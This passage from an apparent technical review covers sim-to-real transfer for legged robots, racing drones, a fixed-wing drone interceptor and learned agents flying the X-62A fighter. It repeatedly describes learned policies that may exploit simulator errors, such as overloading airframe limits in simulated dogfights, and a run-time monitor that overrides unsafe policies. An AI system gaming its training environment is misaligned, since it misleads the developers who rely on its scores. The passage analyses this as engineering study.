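Hwangbo and colleagues dealt with the motor problem in 2019 by learning the motor's behaviour instead of writing equations for it. They recorded the motors of a real ANYmal, an earlier version of the four-legged robot in Singh's audit, as its legs moved. They then trained a neural network to predict the torque from recent joint speeds and recent differences between commanded and actual joint positions. This history lets the network reproduce lag and other effects that depend on what the motor was doing a moment ago. The researchers put the network into an otherwise conventional simulator and trained the walking policy there.

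It makes sense to simulate the limbs with rigid-body equations and the motors with a learned network, since the equations describe limbs fairly well and motors poorly. But the network, like other learned models, may mispredict violent movements that its training data did not include.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Domain randomisation gives up on finding the one right setting. It draws new parameters from a chosen distribution $p$ throughout training and looks for the policy that scores best on average:

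$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \approx \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy and $J(\theta,\xi)$ for its expected score in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. (With few draws, the score on the right is still too optimistic because of simulation optimisation bias.)

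The choice of range determines what the policy learns. Suppose a robot has three possible gaits. Skittering moves it at 2 metres per second but works only if the motor lag is below 5 milliseconds. Walking moves it at 1 metre per second and works up to 50 milliseconds. Crawling moves it at half a metre per second and works at any lag. If the lag is too long for the gait, the robot falls and its speed is zero. The real lag is 20 milliseconds. If training draws the lag evenly from a range, the average speeds are as follows.

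| Lag in training (ms) | Skittering | Walking | Crawling | Gait that training picks | Its real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Skittering | 0 |
| 0 to 8 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Skittering | 0 |
| 0 to 30 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Walking | 1.0 |
| 0 to 120 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Crawling | 0.5 |

Too narrow a range leaves the exploit in place, while too wide a range produces a robot that is safe throughout but never performs well. Even a range that includes the true lag can leave the exploit in place. If 60% of the sampled lags were below 5 milliseconds and the rest were between 5 and 30, skittering would average 1.2 metres per second and training would favour it, even though it fails at the true lag.

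Training for the worst case instead of the average would rule out skittering in every row but the first. It would still lead to crawling in the last row, because it gives even more weight to extreme settings.

A policy can avoid part of this trade-off if it can identify the conditions it is in. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a network learns to infer the hidden physical parameters and the policy adjusts its actions to suit. In the example, a robot that could sense its own lag would use the best gait for each setting, averaging 0.75 metres per second over the widest range and walking at full speed on the real machine. Other researchers widen the range only as the policy succeeds, or use real data to set its width.

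These methods do not help with an effect that every variant of the simulator leaves out. For example, battery voltage drops when several motors draw current at once, which reduces the torque they can produce, and simulators rarely model this. Randomising motor strength by 10% between episodes prepares the policy for a robot that is always a little weak, but not for one that weakens just as it pushes off for a jump.

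A robot's caution can also come from its training schedule rather than from randomisation, in which case narrowing the range of simulators won't help. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, found that a simulated humanoid learning to jump often stayed on the ground to avoid penalties for bad landings. They solved this by allowing deviations of up to 1.5 metres from the intended motion early in training and tightening the limit to 0.3 metres later.

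### Correcting a simulator with data from real humanoids

Gao and colleagues wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to copy athletes' movements, such as jumps and kicks. They argue that randomisation can make policies too conservative for such movements, and that system identification misses errors outside its fixed list of parameters. Their method uses the failures of a first policy to correct the simulator.

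They first trained policies in simulation to follow movements reconstructed from video, with some basic domain randomisation. They ran these on the real robot and recorded its motion. Next they replayed the real commands in the simulator, where the robot drifted away from the recording, and trained a second network to adjust each command so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. If $a_t$ is the command and $\Delta$ is the learned adjustment, the corrected simulator computes

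$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\bigl(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

If a simulated robot can jump only because the simulator overestimates the strength of its motors, the adjustment learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one does. The researchers then trained the original policy further in this corrected simulator, so that it could no longer rely on the extra strength. They removed the adjustment when running the policy on the real robot, because the real motors never had that extra strength.

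To compare methods, they first used a different simulator, IsaacSim, in place of reality. They replayed recordings from IsaacSim in the training simulator and measured the average position error in millimetres.

| Correction to the training simulator | Error after 0.25 seconds | Error after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 |
| System identification | 19.4 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the predicted motion | 24.4 | 68.1 |
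| Learned correction to the commands (ASAP) | 19.9 | 37.9 |

ASAP looks no better than doing nothing after a quarter of a second, but after a full second it has less than half the error. An engineer who checked only the first column would therefore have discarded the best method. Singh's audit also found that short-range accuracy is a poor guide.

The learned correction to the predicted motion also shows that a more accurate replay can produce a worse policy. Over one second, it replayed motion more accurately than system identification did. Yet policies trained with it completed only two-thirds of the hardest motions in IsaacSim, while policies trained without any correction completed them all. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a policy that exploited the correction's errors would look much the same, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

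On the real robot, ASAP reduced the average position error for a kick from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres (18%). For a basketball player's celebration that wasn't in the correction's training data, the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres (30%). These are useful gains on top of basic randomisation. But the hardware test covers two motions and compares ASAP only with the uncorrected policy, so it doesn't show whether ASAP works better than careful system identification on a real humanoid.

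The data were also hard to collect. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, and the violent movements overheated the motors and broke two robots. The team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate. More data of the same kind may not have helped much. In a simulated test, ten times as many samples reduced the final policy's error by only 0.65%.

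None of these results shows that the original policies had learned to exploit the simulator. The case for exploitation would be stronger if the policies had drifted during training towards movements that were possible only because the simulator overestimated the motors.

### One exploit can reverse the ranking

Developers mostly use a simulator to choose between policies, so they need to know whether it ranks them correctly. One measure is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between several policies' simulated and real scores. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones.

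In a hypothetical example, three gaits reach 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second in simulation and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the robot. The simulator overestimates each speed by 0.4, but the correlation between simulated and real speeds is a perfect 1, and the fastest gait in simulation is also the fastest on the robot. A fourth gait exploits a simulator error to reach 2.0 in simulation, but falls over immediately on the robot. If its real speed is counted as 0, including it lowers the correlation to −0.71. A developer who validated the simulator on the first three gaits would have had good reason to trust it, and training for speed would then have selected the fourth.

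A correlation measured before training therefore gives little information about the policies that training will find. The survey's recipe for transfer ends with testing the trained policy on the real system, then adjusting the simulator and retraining. Each round gives developers a chance to catch an exploit that the previous round produced. This process is easier to recommend for a robot dog than for long-range missile combat.

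### Exact simulators or varied ones

Roboticists disagree about whether to focus on making simulators more exact or more varied. The best argument for exactness is that demanding movements leave little room for error. Robots can often move slowly, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the practical ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but a humanoid in mid-jump can't slow down, and neither can a fighter aircraft in a turning fight. ASAP improved on a policy already trained with variation by adding information about how the real ankles behaved, which variation alone doesn't provide. Even Jakobi and colleagues, whose work advocates of randomisation can cite as a precursor, matched their noise to measurements.

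A simulator that is accurate for one task may not be accurate for another. Collins and colleagues compared several physics engines, mostly at default settings, with a real robot arm measured by cameras accurate to a millimetre. When the arm rotated one joint, two versions of the Bullet engine reached the target about a second early but reproduced the way the real arm wobbled as it stopped. The engines that tracked the path most closely showed almost no wobble. Which engine is more accurate for a task depends on whether timing or wobble matters more. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, concludes that better physics and graphics help within a limited domain but don't generalise, and that field testing remains the gold standard.

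In October 2023 DARPA announced a programme called Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT). The theory is that an agent trained across many different crude simulators will learn what they have in common and adapt quickly to reality, perhaps within a day. DARPA's programme page of the same name says that training in high-fidelity simulators can take months or years for military platforms, and notes that nobody can model an adversary exactly.

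In *From Abstraction to Reality*, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) compare the long training times with the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle, and warn that a policy can overfit to the physics of one detailed simulator. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, which found that lower-fidelity simulation transferred better for robot navigation. They also criticise ordinary randomisation for assuming that the gap between simulation and reality is small.

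TIAMAT's simulators would share "semantic anchors", concepts that hold across different environments. For example, doors look different from one another, but they all lead somewhere. An agent that has learned this in several crude simulations might recognise an unfamiliar door, whereas one trained on a single, perfectly simulated door might not.

Using different simulators also partly solves the problem of missing effects. Randomising a simulator that lacks motor lag will never add it, but a second simulator might include it. However, crude simulators tend to leave out the same effects, the ones that are difficult to model. If ten simulators all treat the ground as rigid, an agent trained in all ten will have no experience of mud.

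The programme has two 18-month phases, the first for transfer between simulators and the second for transfer to real machines. Noorani and colleagues name 13 lead institutions with very different methods. The University of Central Florida reports a $1.2 million grant to train policies that still work under the worst of many plausible conditions. In one planned competition, teams will get an hour to adapt to an unfamiliar simulated environment and, later, eight hours to practise with a real four-legged robot on the final terrain. A second competition uses autonomous racing cars.

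Noorani and colleagues describe plans, and DARPA's programme page gives no results, so neither is evidence that the theory works. Success would also mean more in some of the tests than in others. Finding the right object in an unfamiliar building depends heavily on concepts, and crude simulators may well be good enough for that. Racing is closer to air combat because the car has to find the limits of its tyres at high speed, so a good result there would be much more persuasive.

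The two approaches overlap, since TIAMAT also includes some high-fidelity simulation and ASAP started from randomised training. Aljalbout and colleagues point to a middle course in research on learned simulators, where simulators that were more accurate near high-scoring behaviour produced better controllers than simulators that were equally accurate everywhere. An exploit would also appear near high-scoring behaviour, so real-world tests of the highest-scoring policies are probably more useful than another round of general calibration.

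For a combat aircraft, how widely to randomise depends on which part of the simulator is wrong. Engineers can measure how their own aircraft responds to its controls, so randomising widely over its turn rate would reduce performance without any benefit. They can't directly measure how an enemy will fly or how well an enemy missile works. An agent trained on a single detailed guess about either may learn to rely on that guess, so training it against a wide range of opponents and missiles is worth some loss of performance.

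## Racing drones and a learned interceptor

Small drones provide the best public evidence on how learned controllers handle fast flight. They fly close to the limits of their motors and sensors, as a fighter does in a turning fight, and the university teams that build them publish their crashes as well as their wins.

### Swift against three champions

In drone racing, pilots steer quadcopters (drones with four propellers) through a course of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions using only its own sensors and computer. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The human pilots' drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift.

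Swift's perception software estimated the drone's position and speed from motion sensors and the camera's view of the gates. A small neural network turned this estimate into commands for total thrust and rotation rates. The researchers trained the network in simulation. They rewarded it for progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and penalised it for crashing. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation.

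They then flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds. A motion-capture system with cameras around the hall gave the policy very accurate measurements of the drone's position. At the same time, the onboard sensors recorded their own, less accurate estimates.

These recordings revealed two kinds of simulator error, and the researchers fitted a residual model to each. A residual model predicts the difference between simulation and reality, and the simulator adds that difference to its own result. For the drone's motion, the corrected acceleration is

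$$a = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c)$$

where $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the commanded thrust, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the average error in the five recorded moments most similar to the present one. This error was much the same each time the drone flew the same way, so an average was good enough.

Perception errors varied from run to run. At high speed the images blur, the software loses track of visual features, and its position estimate drifts. The second model therefore generates a different random drift for each simulated run, which develops smoothly over time. Independent errors in each frame would be easier for a policy to handle because they tend to cancel out.

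After another 20 million steps of training in the corrected simulator, Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Overall, Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 41% to 77%. The races therefore show that Swift was about as good as the champions, but not that it was better.

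Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The researchers had trained it for a time trial. It had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift also flew fast in the real world without an opponent, so the collisions don't show that its speed came from exploiting the simulator.

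### Flying without the residual models

Kaufmann and colleagues used simulation to test how much the corrections helped. They compared Swift's method with three controllers designed around a simple model of the drone and perfect knowledge of its position: a learned policy, a second policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the track under those ideal conditions, and the precomputed path gave the quickest lap. None could finish a lap once the simulator used either more accurate aerodynamics or realistic perception errors. Swift's method worked in every version, with slightly slower laps.

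The test favoured Swift because the simulated perception errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on. When the researchers gave that model to the other controllers, all of them completed more of the track, but only Swift did so reliably. The experiment doesn't show how the real drone would have flown without the corrections. It also provides little evidence of exploitation, since a controller can fail under realistic conditions simply because it left no margin for error.

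A residual model is reliable only for flight similar to the recordings it was fitted to. If further training leads the policy to fly differently, the five most similar recorded moments may not be very similar. The researchers checked for this by fitting new models to flights of the improved policy and training once more. The resulting policy's lap time differed by only 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction had been enough for this track.

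### Playing flight recordings back through a simulator

Before engineers can correct a simulator, they have to measure how wrong it is. Mysore and colleagues did this for their quadrotor in 2020 by playing recorded motor commands back through the simulator. They took 160 half-second segments from flight recordings. For each segment, they started the simulated drone in the state the real one had been in, sent it the same motor commands, and measured

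$$G_t = \left\|\phi_t^{\text{real}} - \phi_t^{\text{sim}}\right\|_1$$

where $\phi_t$ contains the drone's roll, pitch and yaw rates at time $t$, and the bars mean that the three absolute differences are added together. The commands are identical, so the policy can't cause the difference. It must come from the simulator's physics, or from things the simulator doesn't know about, such as a gust of wind or noise in the recording.

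After 0.003 seconds, the simulated and real rotation rates differed by about 3 degrees per second, and the gap kept growing. At that pace, it would reach about 500 degrees per second by the end of the segment. Mysore and colleagues argue that only the short-term figure matters, because their controller chooses new motor commands 730 times a second and can correct an error before it builds up.

A second test supported this. The controller received the same pilot inputs in simulation and in flight but chose its own motor commands. This time the rotation rates in simulation and in flight differed by an average of only 6.5 degrees per second, even over segments as long as 30 seconds. The simulator was poor at predicting the result of a fixed series of commands, but it was good enough for training a controller that constantly corrects itself.

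This is less reassuring for a policy that chooses tactics. A pilot's input gives the controller a rotation rate to return to after an error, but a dogfighting policy has no such target, and a small error in position may lead it to choose a different manoeuvre.

Playback also covers only manoeuvres that someone has flown and recorded. If a policy learns a new one in training, engineers have to fly it before they can check it. Within that limit, recordings are also useful for system identification. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used measured thrust and acceleration to fit the actuator delay and air drag in their simulator. Their small drone then performed flips using a policy trained only in simulation.

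Mysore and colleagues also found a possible sign of exploitation. Agents that trained for much longer than about a million steps kept improving in simulation but often flew worse on the real drone. The researchers suspect that these agents had overfitted to the simulator, and they stopped training early to prevent this. Simulation optimisation bias would produce the same pattern, but the researchers call their findings preliminary and did not identify a simulator error that the agents relied on.

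### Abu Dhabi and the four-drone races

Swift needed motion capture to collect its 50 seconds of data. The organisers of an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi banned such systems at every stage, supplied the drones and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The winning system, which Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace*, used one camera and reached 100 kilometres per hour. Another team's paper, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reports a top speed of 43 kilometres per hour in the competition's main time trial.

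MonoRace then won a knockout tournament against three pilots. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes all three as former world champions. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the pilots in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final. The recorded times are better evidence of MonoRace's speed than its wins are. It finished the two earlier rounds in 17.2 and 16.6 seconds, while two of the pilots finished their other heats in 19.7 to 24.1 seconds.

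Bahnam and colleagues varied most of the simulator's physical parameters by 40% or more during training instead of fitting residual models. They produced several policies, some faster and some safer, and ran each one 100 times in simulation. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate. All the policies succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs, yet one of the faster policies finished only five of its seven flights on the real track.

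Both of its crashes happened because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, causing large errors in the software's estimate of the drone's position. The simulator gave the policy a nearly perfect position however hard the drone turned, so training did not discourage hard turns.

The crashes are better described as an ordinary loss of performance than as an exploit. The simulator left something out and the policy benefited, but the hard turns were fast in reality too. After the team changed the estimation software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the sensor reached its limit, the same policy completed all three of its remaining flights and kept the speed it gained from those turns.

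MonoRace came only third when four autonomous drones raced together, because it couldn't detect other drones and flew into one. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When they put four copies of a policy trained alone into a simulated race, the copies all took the same racing line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

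Four policies trained together learned to take different lines and almost never collided. When each policy instead raced copies of itself, drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. That is a harsh test, since copies tend to take the same line, but it shows that the earlier safety depended on who the opponents were. The policies had come to rely on their training partners' habits because the training left out unfamiliar opponents, not because of any error in the simulated physics. Of all the racing results, this comes closest to a simulator exploit, and combat agents trained by self-play could develop the same weakness.

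To address this, the researchers trained the policy against a varied group of opponents, including earlier versions of itself and policies trained by other methods. Three drones flying the resulting policy raced Schaepper, one of Swift's former opponents, four times, with motion capture supplying everyone's position. The drones completed 92% of the race distance on average, compared with 58% for Schaepper. In simulation with eight drones, twice as many as in training, the policy's average fell to 56%.

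### A virtual target for a real interceptor

Fixed-wing drones fly more like combat aircraft than quadcopters do, because they can stall and have to bank to turn. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a fixed-wing drone to chase other drones. They were motivated by the threat from Shahed-type strike drones, which are cheap compared with the missiles that air defences fire at them. Human operators still steer most low-cost interceptors during the last part of the chase.

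The interceptor was a 2.9-kilogram model aircraft with a camera in its nose. Detection software drew a box around the target in each image, and the width of the box gave the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

where $W$ is the target's wingspan in metres, $w$ is the width of the box in pixels, and $f$ is the camera's focal length, about 1,108 pixels. A 1.7-metre target appears 188 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 19 pixels wide at 100 metres. The simulator gave the box width a typical error of about 4 pixels at 100 metres, which makes the distance uncertain by about a fifth. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, smoothed these estimates and kept predicting the target's position when the camera lost it. The policy received the filtered estimate and the aircraft's own speed and attitude, and directly set the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder.

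In the first flights, the aircraft had trouble keeping a moving target in view, and the detection software had difficulty picking out the thin profile of a target seen from behind. When an attempt failed, van Hamersveld and colleagues couldn't tell whether the policy had transferred poorly or the camera system had given it bad information.

They separated the two possibilities by testing the real interceptor against an imaginary aircraft. A program used the imaginary aircraft's coordinates and the interceptor's position and attitude to calculate where the target would appear in the camera image, and drew the box there. The Kalman filter and policy then worked as usual, but the detection software could no longer miss the target. Once this worked, they made the imaginary aircraft fly around an oval at 8 metres per second, and finally used a real aircraft.

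| Target | Engagements | Counted as interceptions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 1 turned away about 70 metres from the target |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 2 near misses, 2 aborted |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | 1 chased a bird or another aircraft, 2 other failures |

The virtual target showed that the policy could steer the real aircraft to a point in the sky, which ruled out the most serious concern about it. The count of five slightly overstates the result, since in two of those runs the pilot switched the policy off just before the aircraft passed through the target. The method also couldn't separate the policy's errors from the Kalman filter's. The researchers suspect that bad estimates from the filter caused both aborted runs, and perhaps the failure against the stationary target, but they did not record the filter's output in the stationary tests.

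The results against the real aircraft are harder to judge. In training, an interception meant coming within 3 metres of the target. The target's flight recording failed, so the researchers estimated distances from selected video frames and got 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft came somewhat closer in other frames, and the pilots took over each time to prevent a collision. Without these takeovers, the three chases probably would have ended close to the target, but nobody can say how many would have come within 3 metres.

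Other researchers used the same idea indoors in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a real quadcopter chased a simulated evader around an arena 8 metres square. A virtual opponent lets engineers test real flight dynamics without risking a second aircraft, but the opponent's behaviour is only as realistic as the program that controls it.

### Slow data and a hard turn after the target

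During the early flights, the interceptor's policy received data about its own aircraft only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with updates 40 to 50 times a second. If the aircraft is yawing at 57 degrees per second and the target is 50 metres away, attitude data a tenth of a second old misplace the target by about 5 metres, which would be enough to turn a hit into a miss. Data a fiftieth of a second old misplace it by about 1 metre.

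This mismatch was not an exploit, because the real aircraft could also supply data at the faster rate. Van Hamersveld and colleagues changed the aircraft's software to match the training and describe this as one of their key insights, though they don't report how much it improved the results on its own.

Another mismatch was that training episodes ended at interception, while a real flight continues. After passing through a virtual target, the aircraft turned hard to get it back in view.

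The hard turn wasn't an exploit either, since the policy could receive no reward after an episode ended. Episodes also ended after near misses of 3 to 5 metres, but they continued after wider misses, so the policy probably had some practice at turning back for a target it had overshot. The reward for keeping the target in view encouraged such turns. A hard turn hardly matters for an interceptor meant to explode at its target, but it could be dangerous for an aircraft that has to fly home, especially if a pilot or another aircraft nearby is operating as if the engagement were over.

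A similar problem arose with an earlier version of the policy, which took the elapsed time of the engagement as an input. In training, this time never exceeded 45 seconds. On the real aircraft, the policy's software ran continuously while the operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock soon passed that limit and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had no useful purpose.

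### A simulator that made turning twice as hard

After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered a mistake in the physics of their simulator. It tracked the aircraft's velocity $v$ in fixed coordinates but included a term that belongs only in coordinates that rotate with the aircraft. If the aircraft turns at rate $\omega$, the sideways force per unit of mass should be

$$\frac{F}{m} = \omega \times v$$

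The mistake subtracted another $\omega \times v$ from the aircraft's acceleration, so the same turn needed

$$\frac{F}{m} = 2\,(\omega \times v)$$

An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second and turning at 29 degrees per second needs about 1.3 g of sideways acceleration. In the faulty simulator, the wings had to produce about 2.6 g.

The policy had trained with this error and still intercepted targets in the real world. When the researchers ran it in the corrected simulator without retraining, its performance fell slightly. Such a drop can reveal that a policy was exploiting a simulator error, but this policy had more likely adjusted to the wrong amount of steering, since the error made the task harder and left little to exploit. The error's main effect was probably to keep the policy from learning how tightly the real aircraft could turn.

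For reasons nobody has explained, the policy also swung the rudder from side to side, so the aircraft visibly yawed even in level flight. The swings became smaller as the target came closer. When the researchers fed the policy false distances, the size of the swings varied with the false distance.

They tested several explanations. The swings continued unchanged with a perfect camera, which suggests their purpose wasn't to judge distance from different angles. They didn't appear to help the camera find a lost target, and they didn't slow the aircraft down. The physics mistake is also an unlikely cause, because taking the rudder away from the policy did more harm in the corrected simulator than in the faulty one. When a conventional controller took over the rudder instead, the interception rate barely changed. No test connected the swings to a simulator error, and the aircraft intercepted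 real targets while making them, although they could look like an exploit to someone watching only the video.

### From race tracks to combat

These projects show that policies can work despite large simulator errors when the task is favourable. Combat has few of the task features that helped.

A race track is fixed, whereas an air battle has no gates and nobody can rehearse it fifty times beforehand. Swift's designers fitted their corrections to the same track it raced on, and they warn that the errors they corrected depend on the place, the drone and the sensors. Swift's gate detector could also fail if the lighting changed. MonoRace coped with a track that its designers had not measured precisely, but it had the shape, size and approximate position of every gate.

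Racing opponents also do little to deceive. Swift could win without any information about the other drone, which would be impossible in a dogfight. The pilot of the interceptor's real target did make evasive turns, but along a rectangular route at about 15 metres per second. Shahed-type drones can exceed 69 metres per second, well above the interceptor's top speed of about 40. An enemy could also use decoys. The interceptor had never trained with false detections, and in its first engagement with a real target, both it and its operators mistook something else for the target.

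Drone crashes are also cheap. MonoRace's most reliable policy failed in about five of its 43 flights, mostly because of hardware or development problems. A racing team can repair the drone and fly again the same day, but an air force could not accept that failure rate in a crewed jet. Cheap crashes also make exploits easier to find, because researchers can test a suspicious policy in flight.

Fifty seconds of flight in an F-16 would cost only about $200 at the Pentagon's hourly rate. Full-size aircraft need far more data than that because they fly over a much wider range of speeds and altitudes than small drones, but engineers can still collect recordings, play them back and fit residual models to the errors. They can't do this for an enemy's missiles or pilots, so the methods that worked for small drones are most likely to carry over to the simulator's model of an air force's own aircraft.

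## Learned agents flying the X-62A fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and a recent upgrade also lets an AI agent fly it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used the X-62A to test whether agents trained in simulation could control a real fighter, after running the AlphaDogfight Trials as preparation.

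### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The first flights took place in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 between 1 and 16 December, split between DARPA's programme and one of the laboratory's own. Both programmes' agents fought simulated opponents, DARPA's in dogfights and the laboratory's at long range. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that the agents flew for more than 17 hours in total. DARPA had planned to try smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed its programme, said this saved a year or more.

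By September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That month, an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot at the controls. In nose-to-nose passes the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives the speed as Mach 2 and places all 21 flights before the dogfights, which conflicts with the official figures.)

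The Air Force has never published who won. Hefron told reporters that the outcome was classified and argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing", according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. After a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. His remark is the closest thing to a result, but it doesn't specify whether those wins came in flight or in simulation.

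In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour and up to five g (Fortune, 2024). The ride was a show of confidence, but it added no data on how well the simulator had predicted the aircraft's behaviour.

### What the pilots and engineers noticed

After the first flights, Hefron said that the team had met no major issues but had seen "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA published his statement without saying what the differences were. Shield AI, which supplied agents, gives the most specific account in *Autonomy for the World*. Its engineers learned that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". In their one example, pilots noticed on early flights that the agent closed in too aggressively when trying to get a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The engineers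 added it to the training, and the agent became more precise and safer in later tests.

Shield AI does not publish the rule. A simple version would cap closing speed at a tenth of the distance per second. An attacker 3,000 feet away could then close at 300 feet per second, but would have to slow to 100 feet per second by 1,000 feet.

This failure is hard to classify. The simulated gun may have registered hits too easily during a fast approach, which would make the habit a simulator exploit. The reward may have put too little value on a stable approach, or the real aircraft may have been harder to hold steady than the simulated one. Shield AI presents the episode as a mismatch between simulation and flight, but its engineers fixed the problem by constraining the agent. The company doesn't report whether the habit would have disappeared in a more accurate simulator with the reward unchanged.

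A second disclosure comes closer to an exploit. Hefron told reporters that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added such rules before the live flights. Without them, an agent could gain a large advantage in a dogfight by turning harder than the structure could withstand. In a level turn at 700 feet per second, an aircraft needs about 7.6 seconds to reverse direction at 9 g and 5.7 seconds at 12 g. An agent that gained two seconds in every such turn would soon get behind its opponent.

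The known error could have helped the agents win, but nobody has published how often they exceeded the limits or how much their win rate fell once the limits applied. The drop in win rate would settle whether the error helped them, and the team could probably calculate it from runs it already has.

Public accounts also omit the delay between an agent's command and the aircraft's response, whether the learned agents made the controls oscillate, and how many times they broke a training rule. AFRL says the agents in the December flights stayed within the airspace boundaries. According to Breaking Defense, a DARPA video states that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI's stated aim was "near-zero" safety violations, a slightly weaker standard. Without win rates or measurements of the aircraft's response, outsiders can't work out how large the performance gap was.

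### How the crews stayed safe

Pilots sat in the X-62A on every flight and could disconnect the agent without relying on its software. They never had to do so in the dogfights, according to Kohler.

The agents flew first in pure simulation, then in simulation connected to the aircraft's hardware, and finally in the aircraft. Against the crewed F-16, they began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and flew nose-to-nose passes last. Starting with defence makes sense because the human pilot, as the attacker, largely controls the distance between the aircraft.

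Shield AI's list of limits that ended a fight includes flying below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. In a nose-to-nose pass at the reported speed, the two aircraft go from 2,000 feet apart to 1,000 in less than six-tenths of a second. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would have almost no time to respond. In those passes, safety must have depended mainly on how the team set up the encounter and on the rules in the software.

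To qualify for live flight, Shield AI's agents were expected to win more than 90% of fights they started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. The company also checked how smoothly the agents flew and how accurately they used the gun. These requirements are sensible, but exploiting a faulty gun model would make the win-rate requirement easier to meet.

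DefenseScoop reports that the team trained the agents to respect the aircraft's limits, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules. Training makes the agents likely to obey these constraints but does not guarantee it, and James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was not yet a way to certify a learned flight controller. These are reasons to use run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides a policy that is about to break a safety limit.

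### A safety filter with its own simulator

Many F-16s already carry a simple form of run-time assurance. When a computer predicts the aircraft will hit the ground, it takes over completely, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they tested on the X-62A. It blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches.

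The method rests on a control barrier function, a number calculated from the aircraft's state that is positive when the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. The controller's job is to stop it from going negative. For a minimum altitude, the obvious choice is the height above the floor, $h(x) = H - H_{\min}$, where $x$ is the aircraft's state. But an aircraft 500 feet above the floor in a steep dive has a positive $h$ and no way to avoid breaking through. Guardrails therefore calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now:

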